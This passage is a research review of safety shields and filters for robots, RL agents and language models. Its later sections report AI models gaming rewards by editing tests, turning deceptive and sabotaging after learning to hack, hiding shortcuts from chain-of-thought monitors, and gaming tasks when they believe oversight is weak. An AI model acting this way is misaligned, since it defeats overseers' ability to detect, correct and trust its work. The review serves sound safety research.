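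Adding the same filter to the rivals after training raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points, but barely improved their win rates. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, it reduced the strongest rival's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The rivals kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter's corrections disrupted their play.

A real robot then played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a person. It succeeded in seven rounds in each role, and avoided violations in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. Its closest rival succeeded in five and six, so the advantage is modest for so few trials. A permanent filter can still let violations through. This one was a learned approximation, and about one simulated game in ten included a violation.

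A robot's controller often exists before the filter. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoid controllers that follow a reference movement, such as a recorded reach. If the reference passes through an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back. The controller then pushes the hand forward to catch up with the reference, and the conflict can shake the whole robot.

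Their method, CoFiT, continues the controller's training with the filter on. It also tells the controller about the nearest constraint. The filter's condition on an action a has the form

v · a + β ≥ 0,

where v is the direction in which a change of action moves the robot away from the constraint, and β is the margin left when a is zero. The controller receives v and β, the distance to the constraint, how fast that distance is changing, and a short history of this information and of the filter's corrections. CoFiT adds penalties for large corrections, for proposals that break the condition, and for cases where the filter has to relax its own limits because it cannot satisfy them all.

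Mohnot and colleagues tried this on two existing controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC. The table shows the share of time the simulated robot spent in violation. The filter was on during every test.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
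| With all three (CoFiT) | 1.7% | 11.3% |

Information helped TWIST2 far more than penalties did. A penalty cannot teach a controller to move left of one obstacle and right of another if its inputs are the same in both cases. SONIC gained little, and its average position error rose from 7.1 to 13.1 centimetres, mostly because of training with the filter itself.

In a test where a real humanoid robot reached past a basketball, TWIST2 without filter training violated the safety limit 46.9% of the time, even though the filter was running. The robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. With CoFiT, the robot violated the limit 8.1% of the time and finished all ten trials. The limit included a four-centimetre buffer around the ball, so a violation did not always mean contact.

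Mohnot and colleagues claim no unconditional guarantee, because errors in the robot's model, delays between control steps and relaxed limits can all allow violations. What the agent has learned therefore affects safety even if an imperfect filter stays in place permanently.

### Learning from mistakes gives no guarantee either

The alternative to a permanent shield is an agent that learns to be cautious, but penalties do not guarantee that it will. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava grid, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into lava. On slippery tiles, it had a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. Without a shield, the agent fell into the lava despite the penalty.

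Some of these falls may have come from exploration, since violations were counted during training. But even an agent that had learned the task perfectly might accept some risk. If the discount factor is 0.99, a safer route that takes five extra steps lowers the expected return by about 5%. A 2% risk of falling into lava lowers it by only about 4%, because falling in turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The riskier route therefore has the higher expected return.

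Pranger and Könighofer's shields blocked actions whose risk exceeded 1% or 0.1%. They kept the agent at a distance from the lava, though a few violations still occurred because the permitted risk was not zero. Unlike the penalty, the threshold applies no matter how much reward an action would bring. This is an advantage of keeping the shield, provided the model used to calculate the risk is accurate.

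### How accurate the model has to be

Carr and colleagues describe a shield for agents that cannot observe their exact state. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in, and permits an action only if the agent can still satisfy the rule from every state the action might lead to. The shield's builder must know which moves between states are possible, but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

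What the shield's model must contain depends on the safety rule. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model must include every transition that can really happen. It may also include extra ones, which can make the shield too cautious but not unsafe. A missing transition can make it unsafe. For example, if a rover can slide sideways on ice and the model omits this, the shield may let it drive along the edge of a drop.

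If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal with certainty, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. An extra transition could do harm in this case, because the shield's plan might include a route that does not exist, such as one through a door that is always locked. If the model meets neither condition, a shield generally cannot give the same guarantee.

Nobody can list every possible transition of a physical machine with certainty, so engineers usually assume a limit on the model's errors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 on their real drone, but they treated the largest ones as outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.052. The formal guarantee therefore did not cover the worst errors they had measured.

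*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter designed to work despite errors in its model. In simulation, it kept a humanoid's hands away from its torso and its feet from hitting each other. Both dangers involve only the robot's own body, which is much easier to model than a busy street.

### Sensor errors and computing limits

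Carr and colleagues' theorems allow errors in the transitions but assume that the model of the sensors is correct. That assumption may not hold for shields based on camera images. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the perception network's single best estimate with a set of possible states, chosen to contain the true state with a specified probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. When the images are unclear, there may be no such action, which leaves the agent stuck.

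They also proved a limit on how risk builds up when perception is perfect. If each permitted action has a risk of at most λ and the agent never gets stuck, the risk over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.001, this limit reaches 63% after 1,000 steps. The true risk may be much lower, but the guarantee is weak for long operation unless λ is tiny.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) compared several shields on an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera, with perception errors based on real taxiing data. A shield of Carr and colleagues' type blocked almost every run at the start, because it treats very unlikely positions the same as probable ones and the possible positions required conflicting actions.

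Scarbro and Mangal's own shield accounts for probabilities and for uncertainty in the data used to estimate them. The aircraft still left its safe limits in 25.5% of 20-step runs and got stuck in 21.5%. With a shield that used only the current image, the aircraft left its safe limits in 8.5% of runs but got stuck in all the others, so it never completed a run safely.

The calculations can also become too large to carry out. Scarbro and Mangal could not compute the Carr-type shield for a task with 344 states and 29 possible observations, because there were too many combinations of states the agent might be in. Their own guaranteed method was already impractical for a pole-balancing task with 82 states. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit works only for small state spaces.

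Learned filters can handle more complex machines but give up the exact guarantee. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) built filters for a humanoid from camera images, laser distance measurements, or both. The filter that used both had the lowest collision rate. Li had to train the filters further on data from physical demonstrations before using them on a real robot, where they ran on an external graphics processor. Mohnot and colleagues avoided the perception problem by locating the robot and the ball with a motion-capture system, which most workplaces do not have.

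### Harms that nobody has written down

Every guarantee of this kind starts from a formal rule. "Do not touch a pillar" is easy to express as a distance that must stay above zero, but no comparable formula exists for frightening a pedestrian or treating a customer unfairly. A designer can use a substitute, such as a minimum distance from people, but the guarantee then covers only that distance, and people may still be frightened.

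The optimality theorem implies that an agent trained behind a filter learns to earn as much reward as the filter allows. If the filter misses a harmful action that earns extra reward, the optimal policy takes it. A delivery robot with a perfect collision filter might learn to pass people at high speed, at the minimum permitted distance. Better training would make this more likely, so an agent with a permanent shield still needs to be taught about the harms the shield doesn't cover.

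### Where a permanent shield is realistic

A permanent shield is most realistic for machines with a measurable danger, well-understood movements, reliable sensors and a safe way to stop. The hot-water tank is an easy case, and a slow warehouse robot on a mapped floor is nearly as easy. The operator must also control the whole machine, because someone who can copy the policy may run it elsewhere without the shield.

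A shield can still be useful for a taxiing aircraft with uncertain vision if a person is ready to take over. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a stuck state as a signal to abort or return to manual control. This works on a taxiway, where the aircraft can wait for the pilot, but not when an immediate response is needed.

A failed sensor or a software fault can disable the shield even on a suitable machine. Builders should therefore test the agent in simulation with the shield off, and consider penalising the agent for the shield's corrections during training. The drone trained with a penalty weight of 10 could still fly its route without the shield, which might give an operator time to land it.

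## Language models kept from bad data or bad behaviour in training

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments had learned nothing about harm when their training began. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text that includes accident reports, crime novels and online quarrels. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to act, for example by writing and running code. A shield on its actions can't keep it from learning what harm is, because it has already learned that in pretraining. The question is whether the model will avoid harm it has already learned how to cause.

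A blocked action produces no training signal of its own, so the model keeps whatever tendency it learned from its training text. The model may be cautious about deleting other people's files if most of that text treats doing so as wrong, but it may be willing to delete them if the text is full of people who do it and boast about it.

### Shields for agents that use tools

Language model agents can modify files, leak information and take actions that nobody authorised, so researchers are building shields to prevent this. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a guard model to check each action before it runs. Their training data pairs runs that have the same history but end in a safe or an unsafe action at the risky moment, so the guard can't rely on the history and has to judge the action. *MENTOR* (2026) compares many such shields, including on whether they can enforce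 the order of steps or stop an agent from ending a task before it has met an obligation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small guard with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

All this work is about how well the shield works. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a language model agent with some actions blocked, remove the block, and compare the agent with one trained without it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied how much harmful text a model was trained on, or what happened when a model cheated during reinforcement learning.

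### Models that read only harmless text

Researchers first tried to clean up models that had already been trained on toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it. This raised the question of whether a model can ever fully lose what it learned from toxic text, and made filtering the text before training look attractive.

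In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with several alternatives, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. One model was trained on all the text, another only on text that scored 0, and others also on altered versions of harmful text. A language model rewrote moderately harmful passages to add context and warnings. For example, a passage about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst passages became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. Those dialogues were also turned into educational articles about ethics.

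All the models then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they looked about equally safe. Maini and colleagues next trained them on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, and tested them again. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in this second test.

| Text in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
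|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless text only | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education added | 20.0% |

The mathematics training acted a little like a test with the protection removed, because it weakened the effects of the final safety training and revealed those of earlier training. The model that had read only harmless text did worst. Maini and colleagues think this was because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them.

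The way pretraining changes a model's scores is consistent with this. A language model picks its next token with the same softmax formula as an agent that chooses by score, and each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others. Training on polite text therefore lowers the scores of abusive words even if they never appear, which a mask would not do. But it mostly does so in the situations that polite text describes. A prompt that opens with a request for help with fraud puts the model in a state its training text hardly covered, much as a well-shielded car has no practice driving half a metre from a barrier.

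Other explanations are possible. Strict filtering also removes useful facts, and Maini and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the safe subset could lose a lot of knowledge. Ordinary variation between training runs could also account for part of a gap of five percentage points between two models. The gains further down the table are larger and harder to explain away.

Those gains came from harmful material that carried a correction. Exposure alone does not explain them, since the model that read all the web text had seen the harmful passages in their original form. Similarly, errors helped mainly those people who could recognise them as errors. But the added refusals were also direct practice at what the test measured, so part of the improvement may reflect more practice rather than a better grasp of why something is harmful.

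Maini and colleagues reached the lowest rate, 8.4%, after also inserting a warning tag throughout harmful passages in pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can check how likely the tag is to come next and discard the half of the candidate continuations where it is most likely. That procedure is a shield built from the model's own knowledge, like the learned mask in Craftax, so the 20.0% figure better measures what the model does unaided. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in the later instruction training, the rate after the mathematics problems was about 30%, so the stage at which a model learned to recognise harm evidently mattered.

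*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports adding training material over removing it. Its method improves the model's behaviour by inserting synthetic text into the ordinary pretraining mix, and does not obviously require filtering the rest. The improvement added to the gains from later safety training, and the effect on general abilities was marginal.

### Models that read more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text without rewriting it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a 0 to 25% share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained each version twice.

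The untreated models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. This pattern changed when Li and colleagues applied methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows how toxic the models' responses to one set of prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
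| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Preference training here is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. Steering shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model writes, without changing the weights.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

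E(i) = max |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, and the maximum runs over all the other concepts j. If N concepts share M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, that minimum is 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was well above that of the others, and it fell sharply as Li and colleagues added examples.

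If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may largely coincide with directions for harmless things, so steering away from toxicity would damage those too. Simple classifiers applied to the network's activity were slightly better at detecting toxic text in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, which suggests that this model represents toxicity more distinctly.

The effect of steering on how well the models predict ordinary text supports the same explanation. Li and colleagues measured this as a loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. The model trained on 4chan scored 16.3 for toxicity under weak steering, with a loss of 2.65. The model trained without 4chan needed medium steering to get down to 28.3, with a loss of 2.72. Strong steering raised the loss considerably for both models, and the toxicity score of 2.6 in the table came with a loss of 3.23, up from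 2.62 before steering.

Steering has to run for as long as the model is in use, so in one respect it resembles a shield. Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text is more toxic than the one that was not (49.5 against 41.4). The preference-trained models are better evidence about internalised avoidance, because their training changed the weights and nothing has to run afterwards. Among these models too, the one trained on 4chan text was clearly less toxic. Training on toxic text seems to have helped only by making later correction more effective.

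Beyond 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the model trained without it. Evidence on deliberate attacks is limited. An automated method for finding prompts that defeat safety training succeeded on 80% of harmful requests against the model trained without 4chan text and 82% against the model trained with it. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Li and colleagues used 200 requests, so chance could explain the difference between the steered models.

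### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

A model can fail to give dangerous help because it does not know how, or because it knows how but refuses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning how. They removed biology text that might be relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used a public set of questions on related but harmless topics as a stand-in.

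The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 10% of the total. A gentler version sent suspicious documents from the last stage of pretraining to a trained classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than guessing on the sensitive questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

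O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models trained on unfiltered data and then given safeguards. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles did not bring out the knowledge in the filtered models either, because they had never acquired it. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text but leaves the knowledge in place.

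Keeping a model ignorant therefore protects it more durably than the results in *Safety Pretraining* suggest, where filtering made things worse. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the two studies concern different things. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a small part of the training text, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Rudeness, or a readiness to go along with a bad request, needs no special information and can arise from almost any text. Filtering would then work against dangerous knowledge but not against bad tendencies. In support, they tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues, which did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. Prompts packed with examples of bad answers could also defeat the filtered models.

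O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the passage. Their training had given them no reason to withhold answers, and they had not had any instruction training, which might have taught them to refuse. An agent that can search the web could find such a passage itself. Circuit breaking did make models worse at using the passage, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood harmful retraining and a supplied passage together.

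Filtering training data therefore differs from shielding. Removing an action mask makes the forbidden action available immediately, but removing a text filter after training changes nothing, because the model still lacks the facts. Giving the model the missing passage is closer to switching off a shield. When tested this way, the filtered models had lost an ability but had not learned avoidance.

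O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about the same biology. This did not reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. They suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the false text to make better guesses.

### Learning to recover from a harmful start

Filtering keeps harmful text out of training, but another approach trains models to recover from it. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model learns to begin with an apology, and then continues to refuse. If an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for it, the model may continue that answer instead. To address this, Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

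The racing program that copied a human's laps had the same gap in its experience. Recovery training fills the gap without real harm, because the harmful opening is only text that the trainers supply. The method trains the model in states that a strict shield would keep it from reaching, although it does not involve a shield itself.

In later work, Maini and colleagues cite the finding that safety training is shallow as a reason to start it in pretraining. Their refusals and moral education give the model examples of how to respond when a text already contains something harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a separate guard to steer an exchange to a safe outcome where an ordinary guard would just refuse. This may make the whole system safer, but the guard holds the skill of recovering, so the agent would be left without it if someone removed the guard.

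### Closing the loophole

During reinforcement learning, language models can make mistakes of their own. A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may discover that it can rewrite the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated to earn it without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, hacked at a substantially higher rate.

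In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of what follows from such hacking. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks that the company used for its real models. Once the model had learned to hack, it also deceived people, pretended to share its trainers' aims and tried to sabotage work, although nobody had rewarded it for any of that. Bad behaviour that spreads in this way from a narrow lesson is called emergent misalignment. The researchers found that they could avoid it by preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

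*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This favours preventing mistakes, because an unshielded agent that learns a bad habit may learn worse things along with it. The grid-world experiments could not reveal this harm, since a small network that learns to cut corners near a trap has no other behaviour to which the habit could spread.

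Of these treatments, closing a loophole is most like a plain block, though that depends on how developers do it. If they make the test files impossible to edit, the model's attempts fail, as they would behind a shield. If the model can still edit the files but earns no reward for it, the hack is an error like a pigeon's peck at the green key. Either way, the model can learn that the hack is useless in that setting, but it does not learn that hacking is wrong.

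The runs without hacking also leave open the main question of what a model would do when it meets a new loophole, which a shield-off test would measure. A low misalignment score shows only that the model did not pick up a wider set of bad habits. If some runs had no hacking only because the model never happened to find the hack, those models may also have differed from the others from the start, as Terrace's errorless pigeons may have.

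Developers also cannot count on closing every loophole. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on simple grid tasks that researchers had designed years earlier to expose safety problems, and the models gamed the stated reward there too. The paper attributes this to capable models pursuing an imperfect measure of what their designers want, and argues that better exploration or a better way of assigning credit to actions would probably not be enough to fix it. Results may also depend on the setting in ways that are hard to predict. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training can increase or reduce misalignment, depending on how researchers design the environment.

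### Permitting the hack

Inoculation prompting aims to make a model honest by adding a sentence to the training prompt that invites or excuses cheating, then leaving it out after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that training strengthens the link between a prompt and the behaviour rewarded after it. If all the cheating in training follows an explicit invitation, the model can come to associate cheating with the invitation, which won't appear in normal use.

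*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models on combining numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model writes the expression in one file and a program in another file checks it, but the model can edit that program. When the prompt included the extra sentence from training, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters used this loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for the test, the models almost stopped using it.

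This is the reverse of shield dependence, because the bad behaviour disappeared when the training conditions did. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the prompt controls the hacking and that the models have not deeply internalised it. But their honesty may also depend on the prompt and be no more deeply internalised, since the models can still hack, were rewarded for it thousands of times, and lack only the prompt that triggers it.

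*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context. A tester who runs an inoculated model only without the sentence will find nothing wrong, but a user whose request happens to resemble the sentence may trigger the misalignment. Testers therefore need to include similar cues, just as they need to test a shielded agent with the shield off.

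The method does well at limiting the wider effects of hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that hacked with permission had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never hacked. The harm thus seems to come less from hacking itself than from what it implies. A model that hacks against its instructions is rewarded for acting like a cheat, but with permission the same behaviour counts as following instructions.

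*Shallow Beliefs* found that training a model on invented documents saying that hacking was fine did not protect it from emergent misalignment. After this training, the model expressed the belief far more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and it judged its own hacks more kindly. Evidently, what a model says about an action is a poor predictor of what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

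Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, keep the hack out of the network by rewriting a model's instructions to raise its reward, leaving its weights unchanged. If the new instructions exploit a loophole, they describe it in plain language, and a person can delete those lines before the model is deployed. The model then behaved better and kept its legitimate reward gains. Deleting those lines helps because they hold the bad strategy outside the model, whereas a shield holds the knowledge of what to avoid outside the agent.

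Permitting a hack is less like a shield than closing the loophole is, because nothing limits how often the model commits the violation. This approach would not help where the violation does real damage. The models in *Countdown-Code* made mistakes almost every time in training but almost never in the test, which shows that the number of mistakes in training need not predict behaviour afterwards.

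### Punishing the hack, or the mention of it

The remaining option is to let the model hack and penalise it for doing so, as designers do with an unshielded baseline. This requires designers to detect the hack. An easy way is to read the reasoning that many current models write out before they act, which often includes an explicit plan to take a shortcut.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* examined whether to use monitoring of a model's reasoning in training. A second language model read the reasoning of a model that was solving coding tasks, and it caught far more hacks than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This worked even when the monitor was weaker than the model it monitored. When the researchers made the monitor's judgement part of the reward, a small amount of training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions,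 as the blogger thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The title refers to training on the signal that developers use to find misbehaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

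Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. At the start of the run, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, that share had risen to 36.4%, and features associated with reward hacking had become 26% more common in its solutions.

If that last figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger fall of 61% was in how often words about hacking appeared, so the model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts, but more briefly.

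Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

A simple example shows why a penalty can go wrong in this way. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, so it is worth 0.4 points on average. A shortcut always earns the point, but the model loses a point if a monitor finds the shortcut in its reasoning. A shortcut is then worth 0 points if the model mentions it and 1 if it does not, so an honest attempt scores better than a shortcut the model mentions but worse than one it hides. If the monitor instead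 examined the solution and caught 70% of all shortcuts, any shortcut would be worth 0.3 points on average, less than an honest attempt. With these numbers, the monitor has to catch more than 60% of shortcuts for honest attempts to score higher.

The model could also learn from the silent shortcuts it was already taking, which made up a ninth of the total when the run began. These were not penalised and kept their reward, so training made them more likely.

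Punishing errors teaches a system to avoid them only to the extent that the punishment tracks the errors. Yang and colleagues' robot could reduce its penalty only by moving more safely, whereas Google's model could do so by changing its words, which was easier than changing what it did. An unshielded baseline may therefore be less safe than its record suggests if its penalty depends on a report of the harm.

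Penalising only the final answer is a partial solution. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on the small model Qwen3-4B, describes how this penalty can also change the model's reasoning. The answer depends on the reasoning written before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Training therefore reinforces that reasoning too, even if the penalty is never applied to it. Dragan and Popa cite their run as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That rule removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but penalties on the answer may still exert some indirectly.

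*why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's likelihood of gaming a task depended on what it believed about oversight and about how capable the grader was. This was not a test of removing a shield, since nothing had blocked the model's shortcuts. It is still relevant to such tests, because they all need a baseline, and the natural one is a language model trained with penalties. That model's good behaviour may also depend on conditions, since the belief that someone is checking can restrain a model as a shield would.

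*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. The lower rate could mean that a model is less inclined to cheat, or that it cheats only when it expects not to be caught. Switching off a shield would distinguish these explanations only if the model also believed that the shield was off.
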